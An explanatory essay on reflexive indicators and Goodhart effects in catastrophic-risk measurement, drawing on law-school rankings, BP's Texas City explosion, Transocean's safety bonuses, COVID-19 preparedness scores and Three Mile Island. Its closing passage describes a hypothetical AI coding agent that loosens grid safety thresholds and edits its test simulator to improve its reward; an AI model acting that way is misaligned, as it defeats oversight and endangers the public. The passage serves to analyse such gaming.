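# Reflexive metrics and the design of indicators for catastrophic risk

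## What reflexive indicators are and why catastrophic risk makes them hard to design

A reflexive indicator is a number that changes the thing it measures. The change can come from taking the measurement, publishing it or acting on it. Social scientists and philosophers have written about such effects since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly for indicators such as school rankings, crime figures and opinion polls, where mistakes were tolerable and could be corrected later. Regulators and companies also use indicators to judge how close a bank, a reactor or an AI laboratory is to disaster, and in these cases the usual ways of correcting a mistake are mostly missing.

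American law schools are a well-documented case. *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking colleges in 1983 and added a yearly issue on graduate and professional schools in 1990. In *rating the rankings* (2009), the sociologists Espeland and Sauder summarize their research on how law schools responded. Many spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures for the professors and administrators who fill in the magazine's reputation survey, although most administrators admitted they rarely read other schools' brochures. Schools moved scholarship money from students in need to students with high entrance-test scores, because the incoming class's average score counts towards the rank. Careers staff cut back on counselling to track down every graduate's job status. One dean told them that almost everything the school did now began with asking how it would affect the ranking.

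This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. An indicator, or metric, is a quantity that people use to judge the state of something and make decisions about it, as applicants use a school's rank. Nobody can measure the quality of a legal education directly, so the magazine uses proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for it, such as test scores and employment rates. A target is a value of an indicator that people are rewarded for reaching or punished for missing; careers staff who failed to improve the placement figures risked losing their jobs. Reactivity is the change in people's behaviour caused by knowing that they are being measured.

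Gaming is a narrower term that means improving an indicator by methods that do not serve its purpose, whether or not they break a rule. One college offered new graduates $5 sandwich vouchers in exchange for $1 donations, which raised the share of alumni who give. Some schools encouraged or required faculty to take their leave in spring, because the ranking counts students per teacher in the autumn. Others temporarily moved admitted students with low scores into part-time or night programmes. It is not always clear whether a method counts as gaming. A school that uses scholarships to attract high scorers does end up with a class of high scorers, but people can disagree about whether that makes it a better school.

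This evidence comes largely from interviews, so it shows the kinds of response better than their size, but it does suggest that the responses last. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), a conversation in which the sociologists Espeland and Sauder look back on their work, Espeland recalls that deans tried to resist the rankings and failed because applicants kept using them to decide where to study. Candidates for a deanship now face questions about the rankings at interview. Sauder suspects that newer deans take the rankings for granted, though he calls that a question for further research. Competition between rankings seems to weaken their influence somewhat. Half a dozen prominent publications rank business schools, and Espeland and Sauder found that those schools kept more freedom than law schools, where one magazine has a near monopoly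 on rankings.

### Three claims from the 1970s

The British economist Charles Goodhart met the problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have weakened them anyway, but the breakdown looked worst for the measures the central banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once an authority uses it to control something. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called Britain's experience with the system it had adopted in 1971 troublesome and at times unhappy. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an entry in his own voice that a central-banking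 blog reposted, he describes the law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The most quoted version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more it distorts the social process it should monitor. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, illustrate both effects. Officers could raise the rate by not recording complaints, which made it inaccurate. Burglars could also earn lighter sentences by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, sometimes ones they had probably not committed, which distorted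 the justice process itself. Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also observed that people in Chicago trusted the census, which had few safeguards, more than the vote count, which had many. He thought they were right to, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided very little.

In 1976 the American economist Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that statistical models of the economy could forecast well in the short run and still give no useful information about what a different policy would do. The coefficients in such models summarise people's decisions. People decide partly on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they should expect. Lucas worked through household spending. Suppose that households spend a fraction k of what they take to be their lasting income and ignore temporary ups and downs.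 An economist who compares spending with current income will then estimate that households spend this much of each extra dollar:

k × (variance of lasting income) ÷ (variance of lasting income + variance of temporary income)

If k is 0.9 and the variance of lasting income is three times that of temporary income, the estimate is about 0.68. If a government then makes frequent temporary tax changes until the two variances are equal, the estimate falls to 0.45. Households are as willing to spend as before, but a rise in income is now a weaker sign of their future income, so the old coefficient would have misled a government that relied on it.

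These three claims describe different problems, though writers often treat them as one. Goodhart's is about a statistical regularity that fails when an authority relies on it, whatever the cause. Campbell's is about corruption, first of the number and then of the work it measures. Lucas's requires only that people sensibly revise their plans when policy changes, even if nobody cheats and there is no target. In his entry, Goodhart also blames the authority, whose role Campbell and Lucas leave in the background. An authority that has set a target wants to show that it met it, and may ignore manipulation it sees by the people it regulates.

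The more recent term "Goodhart effect" covers some of the same cases. It means the weakening of the link between a proxy and the real goal when someone uses the proxy to select or control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which have their own mathematics. One of them needs no human reaction, because anyone who picks the highest scores on an imperfect measure also tends to pick the largest errors.

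Whether Campbell or Goodhart came first is disputed. Manheim and Garrabrant think Campbell arguably did. He presented a version of his paper at Visegrád in Hungary in May 1974, the year before the Sydney conference, though it was not published until December 1976. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim 2018) says the two men noticed the problem independently, which seems the safest reading. Lucas did not claim to be first and credited much of his argument to earlier economists, including Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight.

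### Changing the data and changing the world

When an indicator changes, its designer needs to know whether the thing it measures changed or only the data. In *Reflexive Measurement*, the philosopher Michelson (2023) distinguishes measurements that affect only the data from those that alter the phenomenon under study. A person who lies to a pollster about a controversial politician still holds the same opinion afterwards, so only the data are affected. Michelson's example of the second kind is the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which some volunteers playing prisoners withdrew, and some playing guards turned sadistic, within five days. The law schools' actions had both kinds of effect. Sandwich vouchers raised the giving rate without making any graduate more loyal, whereas the shift in scholarships changed who could afford to attend.

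The distinction affects how the error can be corrected. If a badly worded question shifts everyone's answers in the same direction by the same amount, a statistician can estimate the bias and subtract it. Michelson accepts that this is often reasonable, but it fails when the measurement changes who answers, because subtracting a constant cannot recover missing replies. Before the 2020 US census, then-President Donald Trump repeatedly spoke of adding a citizenship question. Michelson calculates that the number of Hispanic residents who did not complete the census more than tripled compared with 2010, and he thinks Trump's hostility to undocumented immigrants probably contributed. The count also took place during a pandemic, however, and comparing the two years cannot separate the causes.

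Michelson treats awareness as necessary for reflexivity and illustrates this with a stoplight. A researcher counting the cars that wait at a junction keeps stepping, without noticing, on the cable that powers the light, so the light changes at the wrong times and the traffic changes too. The measurement disturbs what it measures, but Michelson does not count the study as reflexive because the drivers do not know that anyone is studying them. He stops short of calling awareness sufficient. People might change their habits to frustrate alien social scientists who have no detectable effect on Earth, and it would be odd to say that the aliens' science had caused the change.

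According to Michelson, the investor George Soros and the economist Eric Beinhocker treat reflexivity as a property of whole systems in which agents with goals and limited understanding interact with their surroundings. Michelson adopts their idea of an agent, which need not be human, but finds their approach poorly suited to small investigations such as a laboratory study.

The wide definition at the start of this section is more useful for designing an indicator, because a researcher standing on the cable ruins the count whether or not the drivers know they are being counted. Reactivity is the narrower case in which the people being measured know about the measurement, and it needs a different remedy. Stepping off the cable fixes the researcher's mistake, but it is harder to deal with drivers who know about the count and have a reason to care about the result. Predictions that people make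 true or false by believing them are also a harder problem, and the one philosophers have studied longest.

### What catastrophic risk takes away

Banks, power grids and the world economy are complex systems, whose many parts adapt to one another so that the behaviour of the whole does not follow simply from the parts. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025) contrasts them with a jet engine, which is intricate but which engineers can largely understand one component at a time. A change in a complex system sets off feedbacks, some of which damp the change while others enlarge it. When the balance between them tips, the system can shift suddenly. Part of the danger is endogenous risk, which people produce by responding to risk. For instance, when food prices jump, governments restrict trade, and prices usually rise further.

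Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment in which someone ties together a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Each ladder is now much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. An inspector who counted fallen ladders every month would report a great improvement, but the count would not measure the risk of all the ladders falling together.

The same researchers suggest the death of a tenth or more of humanity as a rough reference point for global catastrophe. A reactor meltdown or the failure of a banking system is far smaller, but it raises the same difficulties in a milder form. The most obvious difficulty is that the outcome is rare or has never happened. Goodhart could see the monetary regularities failing because new figures for income and prices kept arriving. The designer of a catastrophe indicator has no such series, and so can't validate the proxy in the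 ordinary way, by comparing it with the outcome. A record without disasters is weak evidence of safety, since a disaster with a 3 percent chance of happening each year still has about a one in twenty chance of not happening for a whole century.

Averages fail as well, because a few extreme events account for most of the loss. If a hazard causes 1 unit of loss in an ordinary year and 10,000 units in one year out of a thousand, its true average is about 11 units a year. Yet roughly nine centuries in ten would contain no extreme year and would show an average of 1. More data from ordinary years only makes the wrong figure look more precise. The size of a trigger is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. In March 2021, one container ship blocked the Suez Canal, and billions of dollars of trade were lost.

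Most indicators are improved after they fail. A magazine can change the weights in its ranking the next year, and a central bank can abandon a monetary target. This trial and error works only if the system survives the error. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe tipping points, where a small push causes a large change that is hard to reverse. They also note that societies often lose the tools and skills that newer technology replaced, which makes it even harder to go back. It is unclear whether the world could recover from a global collapse, so designers have to find an indicator's faults before a catastrophe exposes them.

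Designers of indicators for catastrophic risk often lack an independent check on the data. Campbell described an American experiment that paid contractors according to pupils' test gains, in which an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had been teaching the answers to the test. Catastrophic risks often leave little room for such an evaluator. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that 78 companies and state bodies account for more than 70 percent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, that nine states possess nuclear weapons, and that a handful of companies lead in AI. This concentration does not by itself prove that the same organisations control the evidence, since emissions leave traces that outsiders can measure. But outsiders learn the state of a warhead or an unreleased AI model mainly from its owner, who may have reasons not to be fully candid. Even law schools, which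 had only their reputations at stake, sometimes praised Espeland and Sauder's project but refused to be studied themselves.

Because there is so little chance to correct an indicator afterwards, the designer has to do most of the work beforehand. The designer chooses what to measure, estimates how far people can push the measure before it misleads, and predicts how people will respond to it and to anything the designer publishes, first individually and then collectively. The designer then sets the thresholds at which someone must act, arranges to get truthful data, and plans how to test the indicator and retire it when it fails.

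## Choosing what to measure before any catastrophe has happened

A designer with no past catastrophes to learn from can study the safeguards that would prevent one. The designer states the outcome to avoid, draws the causal paths that could lead to it, lists the barriers on each path, and chooses indicators of their condition. A barrier is a safeguard that must fail, usually along with others, before the catastrophe occurs.

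The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005 followed such a path, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reconstructed in its official investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Relief valves opened, and the liquid ran into a drum whose stack led to the open air. It shot out of the stack in what the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) calls a geyser-like release and formed a vapour cloud that caught fire and exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180.

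Several barriers could have stopped this sequence. Level instruments that worked would have warned the operators, and a safety review before the restart might have caught the faulty instruments. A flare, which burns off escaping gas, could have replaced the open stack. Managers could have moved the occupied trailers farther from the unit and sent away staff not involved in the restart. All these barriers were missing or faulty that day, and an inspector could have checked most of them beforehand. In more than three-quarters of the restarts over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's level gauge.

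The first step, stating the outcome, is easy to rush. BP's goal of "no accidents, no harm to people" covered both sprained ankles and explosions, which have different causes, and a company can be good at preventing one and bad at preventing the other. Engineers use "personal safety" for the prevention of slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time, and "process safety" for the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. Process safety depends on equipment design, inspection, alarms and training.

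The second step is often left incomplete. Arnscheidt and colleagues observe that early work on global catastrophic risk tended to equate risk with the hazard, such as an asteroid or a pathogen, and neglected how vulnerable the world is when the hazard arrives. A path to a pandemic catastrophe therefore has to run from the new virus through late detection and overwhelmed hospitals to the deaths.

### What a clean record is worth

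Suppose a dangerous event, such as an overfilled tower, happens once a year. Four barriers stand between it and a catastrophe, each fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent. The yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Each missing barrier raises that chance tenfold, but the record of catastrophes changes much more slowly.

| Barriers in place | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of 30 years without one |
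|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 4% |

If an inspector thinks a plant is equally likely to have four barriers or two, learning that it has gone thirty years without an accident should raise the probability of four only from 50 percent to about 57 percent. Monthly tests of each barrier would show which is true within a year, because a sound barrier would fail about one test in ten and a missing one would fail every test.

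This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the barriers fail independently. If one shared cause, such as a power cut, accounts for half the failures of two of the barriers, each still fails one time in ten, but that cause makes them fail together 5 percent of the time. The chance that both fail rises from 1 percent to about 5.3 percent, and the yearly chance of catastrophe rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,900. If the same cause disabled all four barriers, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 20.

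Testing each barrier separately would not reveal this, because each would still fail one time in ten. The designer has to test barriers together, or list what they share, such as a power supply, a maintenance crew or a budget. At Texas City, faulty instruments, overdue inspections and thin staffing were all connected to years of cost-cutting, so treating them as independent would have made the plant look far safer than it was.

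### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as deaths, fires or leaks. Leading indicators measure conditions that come before harm, such as the share of safety valves overdue for inspection. The label depends on the outcome chosen in the first step. A leak is a lagging indicator of a pipe's condition, but it also gives early warning of an explosion.

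The main drawback of a lagging indicator is delay, because managers learn of a fault only after something has gone wrong. That delay is unacceptable for catastrophes, and past accidents often have too little in common for one to predict the next. Leading indicators provide plenty of data early, but the designer has to assume that the measured condition affects the risk of catastrophe. Manheim gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for the number of questions asked. Students then ask more questions, including ones that get in the way of learning.

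Leading indicators are also harder to define and collect. After the explosion, BP appointed an outside panel, usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) found that the refineries counted overdue pipe inspections in different ways. Toledo reported 1,803 overdue measuring points at the end of 2005, while Carson reported 362 overdue piping systems, each with many such points. Nobody could tell from these figures which refinery was worse. Equipment can also fail when every inspection is up to date, so a good figure did not guarantee safety.

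Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommends measuring each important safeguard with both a leading and a lagging indicator, an approach it calls dual assurance. For relief valves, the leading indicator might be the share tested on time, and the lagging indicator the number that failed to open when needed. If valves are tested on time but still fail to open, the tests are probably missing something.

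### Injury rates at Texas City and Transocean

BP measured safety at its refineries mostly by injury rates. These were familiar and easy to collect, American law already required companies to record them, and they seemed to be improving. In July 2004, managers at the Texas City refinery told the visiting head of BP's refining business that the site had its "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the site told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever.

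Reported leaks at Texas City, by contrast, rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. Better reporting could explain some of that rise, but the refinery's equipment was also out of service more often, and three people died there in 2004. A consultant surveyed 1,080 employees and found an exceptional fear of catastrophe. The site's safety plan for 2005 warned that someone was likely to be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

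BP's senior managers had some of this evidence but put more trust in the injury rate. The company's head of refinery safety told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because injuries had fallen. Rewards also drew attention away from process safety. The share of process-safety tasks that staff closed on time fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the manager responsible linked the fall to the removal of that measure from the bonus formula in 2003. This is one manager's explanation, and there is no comparison site to test it against, but it fits the way people generally neglect work that is no longer rewarded.

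BP could not have detected the danger of an explosion from its injury rate, because explosions are so rare that in most years they add nothing to it. The rate mainly reflects how well a company prevents falls and vehicle accidents. BP had reason to know this, since it had acknowledged after three serious incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000 that injury figures could give a false sense of security. In 2003 its safety department told a board committee that it would start to monitor leaks and overdue inspections, but the following year's report contained no figures for either. The government made a similar mistake. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* quotes a Chemical Safety Board investigator who said that federal inspectors concentrated on sites with high injury rates. They had made only one planned process-safety inspection of Texas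 City, in 1998.

Five years later, the same confusion affected a bonus scheme. On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. Barr (2011) reported in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* that the company nevertheless called 2010 its best year for safety by certain statistical measures in its next annual statement to shareholders. Transocean (2011) explained how it had calculated this in a letter to the American securities regulator.

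A quarter of the executives' bonus depended on two equally weighted safety measures. The first was the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. The result was 0.74 against a target of 0.73, which earned 95.2 percent of the target payment. The second scored each incident by how badly it could have hurt someone, from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a death, and also divided the total by hours worked. The result was 35.4 against a target of 38.0, which earned 134.8 percent. The average was 115 percent, so the formula called for an above-target safety payment in the year of the explosion.

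The second measure was a sensible attempt to fix the first because it also counted near misses, such as a heavy tool that falls and hits no one. But its scale stopped at 30, so an accident that could kill a whole crew scored no higher than one that could kill one person. Dividing by the hours worked across the whole fleet reduced the effect of such an accident further. Neither measure covered the barriers against a blowout.

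The board's pay committee saw the problem and cancelled the payment for the injury rate, which cut the safety part to 67.4 percent of target. It had been stricter before: it paid nothing for safety in 2008 because of deaths, and in 2009, after deaths in four regions, it cancelled the executives' whole bonus. After widespread press coverage, senior executives said they would give their 2010 safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, according to Dittrick, in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

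### Whether the replacements predict accidents

After Texas City, BP's central management began tracking six process-safety indicators. Three are leading: overdue inspections and tests, completed assessments of major accident risks, and recommendations carried out. The other three are lagging: uncontrolled releases, major incidents caused by equipment failure, and lesser ones that could have been major. The Baker Panel and the Chemical Safety Board wanted common indicators for the whole industry. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four tiers, from large releases down to the discipline of daily operations.

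These indicators are a good alternative to injury rates because they are closer to the causes of explosions, but there is much less evidence that they predict explosions. The Baker Panel called leading indicators useful but "not absolutely predictive", and it argued from engineering, without comparing plants' scores with their later accidents. Its data also show the risk of generalizing from one case. Toledo, a small refinery, had 99 leaks in 2005, more than five times as many as the next-worst of the four refineries other than Texas City, but it had no disaster like the one at Texas City. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reported that the board marked the anniversary by praising the industry's progress, but progress in adopting safeguards does not prove that the indicators can forecast a disaster.

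Proving that an indicator predicts catastrophes would be hard. Suppose researchers divide plants into two equal groups, one with good scores and one with bad, and the bad group really has twice as many catastrophes. They would need about 70 catastrophes to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the plants average one catastrophe each per thousand years, it would take 140 plants about five centuries to have 70.

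Researchers can make faster progress by testing each link separately, for example whether overdue inspections predict leaks and whether leaks predict fires. Manheim warns against joining such links too quickly, because one measure may correlate with a second, and the second with the goal, while the first has no useful relation to the goal. For instance, tall people and well-coordinated people are both better at basketball, but very tall people tend to be less well coordinated. A chain of correlations therefore needs a mechanism behind each link, such as corrosion that an inspection would have found.

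### Health-security scores and COVID-19

Two sets of pandemic preparedness scores existed before COVID-19, which allowed a rarer kind of test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, based on 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and the United States ranked first with 83.5. The other set came from the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary World Health Organization review in which outside experts help assess 19 areas of a country's capacity. It was meant to track a country's own progress, but people also use it to compare countries.

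In the first results, countries with better scores tended to have more recorded COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared both scores with recorded deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020 and found weak positive correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, neither score predicted deaths, but each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 percent higher. Countries with better scores did not clearly find their first case sooner either. The number of infected travellers likely to arrive from China explained most of the difference in timing.

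However, recorded deaths were a poor outcome to compare the index with. A country with good laboratories finds more of its COVID-19 deaths, so preparedness can make the recorded toll look worse. Rich countries also have older populations, and older people were more likely to die of the disease. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) supports the first explanation. Of all the parts of the index, the score for detecting outbreaks best accounted for first-wave deaths missing from the official counts.

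Later studies corrected for missing deaths and for age. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) examined deaths in the 300 days after each country's first case, holding national income constant. With recorded deaths, a 10 percent higher index score was associated with a death rate 1.03 times as high. Correcting for missing deaths lowered the ratio to 0.93, and also correcting for age lowered it to 0.90, or about 10 percent fewer deaths. The uncertainty range was from no effect to about 20 percent fewer deaths. Joint External Evaluation scores had a somewhat stronger association with lower death rates, with a ratio of 0.85 for the overall score and 0.73 for the detection score.

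Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, also found lower mortality in better-prepared countries after standardising excess deaths for under-reporting and age. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected from earlier years, so they include undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths. Some of these researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, so agreement from other teams is more valuable.

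Some outside analyses supported the index, but only under certain conditions. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom over time. The correlation between score and death rate was 0.52 early in the pandemic, disappeared by the end of 2020 and reached −0.55 by July 2021, so an assessment in the first summer would have reached the opposite conclusion from one a year later. A briefing from New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reported that higher scores strongly predicted lower age-adjusted excess mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relation to it in island countries. Islands can close their borders more easily, which may have mattered more than the capacities the index measures.

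The most serious doubt concerns wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when the researchers analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. Splitting a small sample makes any real effect harder to detect. The researchers also used the index's 2021 edition, which may partly reflect how countries had responded to the pandemic.

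On this evidence, the early claim that the scores had failed was too harsh, because it relied on deaths that countries counted unequally. The scores do seem to contain some information about which countries would suffer most. It is much less clear that a country would have saved lives by raising its score and changing nothing else. The scores probably partly reflect wealth and competent government, which a health ministry cannot acquire by doing better on the 140 questions.

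### Combining several measures

Both health scores are composite indices, which combine many measures into one number. Composites are easy to publish and compare, but averaging lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. Haider and colleagues calculated the overall Joint External Evaluation score as a plain average of its 19 areas. A country that scored 100 in every area and then fell to zero in one disease-detection area would lose only about 5 points overall.

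Whether an average of component scores is a good indicator depends on how the components combine to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a country must detect an outbreak, report it and contain it, and failure at any step lets the disease spread. If each step works 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the average is 80 percent and the country stops about 51 percent of outbreaks. If detection works 40 percent of the time and the other steps always work, the average is still 80 percent, but the country stops only 40 percent of outbreaks. If detection never works and the other steps always do, the average is 67 percent even though the country stops no outbreaks.

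Designers can keep a strong score from hiding a weak one by publishing the scores separately, or by setting a minimum for each safety barrier that no other score can offset. At BP, managers instead merged the figures as they moved up the company. By the time the figures reached the head of refining and marketing, nobody could see any individual refinery's results.

Several measures of the same thing can still be better than one, provided that their errors differ. If each of n measures has an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the error of their average is:

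s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If each measure is typically off by 10 points and the errors are unrelated, averaging four measures reduces the error to 5 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four measures reduce it only to 7.9 points, and a hundred only to 7.1. With correlated errors, more than a handful of measures of the same kind add expense but very little accuracy. Manheim recommends combining imperfect measures to reduce error, but he also notes that a complicated metric is harder to understand and may motivate people less.

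Agreement between measures can therefore be misleading. The two health scores had a correlation of 0.82, but they assess similar capacities, so both could miss the same problem, such as a government that has good laboratories and ignores them. BP's days lost to injury and its recordable injuries both measured personal safety, and adding more measures of that kind would not have measured process safety.

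Combining measures is more useful when different people collect them from different evidence. BP's figures for its Cherry Point refinery in Washington State showed no overdue inspections of vessels, tanks or safety valves in 2002. An audit team that year found 81 vessels, 37 tanks and 89 safety valves overdue for inspection. Staff might have cleared the backlog before the year-end count, but the Baker Panel's consultants later found overdue vessels and pipes there too. The panel decided it could not trust the refinery's nearly perfect figures.

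## Estimating how far an indicator can be pushed before it misleads

An indicator can mislead even when everyone who collects and reports it is honest. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart effects, and only the adversarial one requires someone with different goals. The other three (regressional, extremal and causal) each limit an indicator in a different way and require different remedies.

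### Regressional effects: high scores are partly luck

Suppose an inspector's score for a site equals the site's true safety plus random noise. Safety and noise are independent, and both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If a site scores 3, its expected true safety is only 1.5.

The score of 3 could come from a true safety of 3 and no noise, or from 1.5 of each, or from any other split. A true safety of 3 is very rare, while values of 1.5 are fairly common, so the even split is about nine times as likely as the first. Averaging over every possible split gives 1.5. In general, the expected true safety is the score multiplied by:

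variance of true safety ÷ (variance of true safety + variance of noise)

This is the same fraction as in Lucas's formula for household spending, with safety in place of lasting income. Here it equals one half, so a regulator who wants an expected safety of 3 must require a score of 6. A site that scores 3 has less than a 2 percent chance of having a safety of at least 3.

Every inexact measure is subject to this effect, but it is the mildest of the three. The site with the highest score is still the best choice, and the regulator goes wrong only if it takes the score literally or misreads what happens next.

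Britain's speed cameras show how large that misreading can be. The national programme chose sites partly because they had had many recent collisions. Some of these roads were dangerous and others had just had a few unlucky years, so collisions would have fallen at many of them without a camera. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Allsop's *The effectiveness of speed cameras* discusses an analysis of 216 urban sites that tried to separate this effect from that of the cameras. At sites with mobile cameras, fatal and serious collisions fell by 51.6 percent after adjusting for the general trend, but by only 17.6 percent after also adjusting for regression to the mean. At sites with fixed cameras, the second adjustment reduced the fall from 38.9 to 23.5 percent.

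The usual correction for regression to the mean replaces a site's own record with a weighted average of that record and the average for similar sites. The hard part is deciding which sites are similar. Allsop quotes one analyst's complaint: "Give me an appropriate mean, and I will gladly allow for regression to it!" He suspects that the analysis overcorrected, because it compared camera sites with ordinary roads, and he notes that the 216 sites were not typical of the programme. But older records from some areas support making some correction. Their counts of serious collisions or casualties rose from 757 in the three years before the baseline period to 910 in the baseline period, when the national trend implied a fall to about 681. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) also found some regression to the mean around mobile cameras in North Yorkshire. A regulator who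 inspects the worst-scoring chemical plants should likewise expect their scores to improve on average even if the inspections achieve nothing.

### Extremal effects: the old relation fails where it matters

Designers usually learn how an indicator relates to safety by observing the system under normal conditions. An extremal effect occurs when selecting for the indicator pushes the system into conditions where that relation no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes.

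The model may have been too simple. Suppose the damage to a pipe equals the load plus 0.01 times the cube of the load, and engineers have only seen loads up to 2. If they assume damage equals load, they are never wrong by more than 4 percent in that range, but at a load of 10 they predict damage of 10 when the true figure is 20. The same law governs both ranges, so tests at higher loads, or more precise tests at low loads, would reveal the mistake.

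Alternatively, the system may enter a different regime. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the goal equals the indicator plus a constant, and the constant changes once the indicator passes a break point. Even a designer who knows the first constant perfectly cannot infer the second from it. They give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was built for. More data from calm days would not reveal that error. The designer has to understand the mechanism well enough to know where it changes, or test beyond the break point.

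The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 involved a change of regime. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the plant had no direct measurement of the water covering the reactor core. Operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the cooling system under pressure. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) reports that they learned to treat a high enough level as a sign that there was enough water. The rule worked in normal operation. Devanney adds that pressure and water level always moved in the same direction in the training simulator.

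That morning a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened and stuck, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. When pressure falls far enough, steam can form elsewhere in the system and push water up into the pressurizer, so the water level there can be high while the core is losing water. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators feared the system was too full and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the full flow would have prevented the damage even with the valve stuck open.

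The plant entered the new regime because of a fault rather than selection, but the learned relation failed in the same way. The point where it failed could also have been found beforehand. In September 1977, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the level had risen while the pressure fell. That reactor was at only 9 percent power, and the leak was stopped after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority analysed the problem more than a year before the accident, but nobody warned the plants' operators.

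### Causal effects: acting on the indicator breaks the link

Regressional and extremal effects can arise when a regulator only chooses among existing sites. Causal effects arise when the regulator changes the system. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to building windmills where the wind is strong, since enough windmills will alter the wind. Even a regulator who understands the system perfectly may destroy the correlation between the indicator and what it is meant to track. Causal effects fall into three general cases.

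In the first case, the regulator acts on a shared cause of the indicator and the goal. Three Mile Island's control room had a light for the relief valve, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The light and the valve normally agreed because the signal controlled both. Once that signal was sent, though, the light looked the same whether or not the valve had closed. The President's Commission found that the operators trusted the light and did not heed other signs of the leak.

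In the second case, the regulator acts on an intermediate link between the goal and the indicator. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine an AI coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and the number of outages falls, but that number now mostly reflects the new settings instead of the strain on the grid. Loosening the thresholds also removes protection, so a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely as the indicator improves. A well-meaning engineer with the same target could make the same mistake.

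In the third case, the agent manipulates the indicator directly. The imagined agent also has to pass regular simulation tests, so it edits the simulator. This has no effect on the grid, but the test results are no longer evidence about it. Manheim and Garrabrant's equivalent example is a teacher who changes the grades.

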